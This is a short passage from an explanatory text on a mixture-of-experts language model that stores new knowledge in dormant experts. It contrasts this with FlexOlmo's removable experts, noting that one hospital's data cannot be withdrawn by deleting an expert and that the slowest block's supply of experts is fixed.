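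Putting new knowledge in new parameters protects the old knowledge, but these experts are not replaceable the way FlexOlmo's are. Each one holds whatever the model had recently learned, on any subject, so nobody could withdraw one hospital's data by deleting an expert. The reset does not free space in the slowest block, which has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. That block uses up another dormant expert each time it takes in knowledge, and its supply of them is fixed when the developer builds the model.
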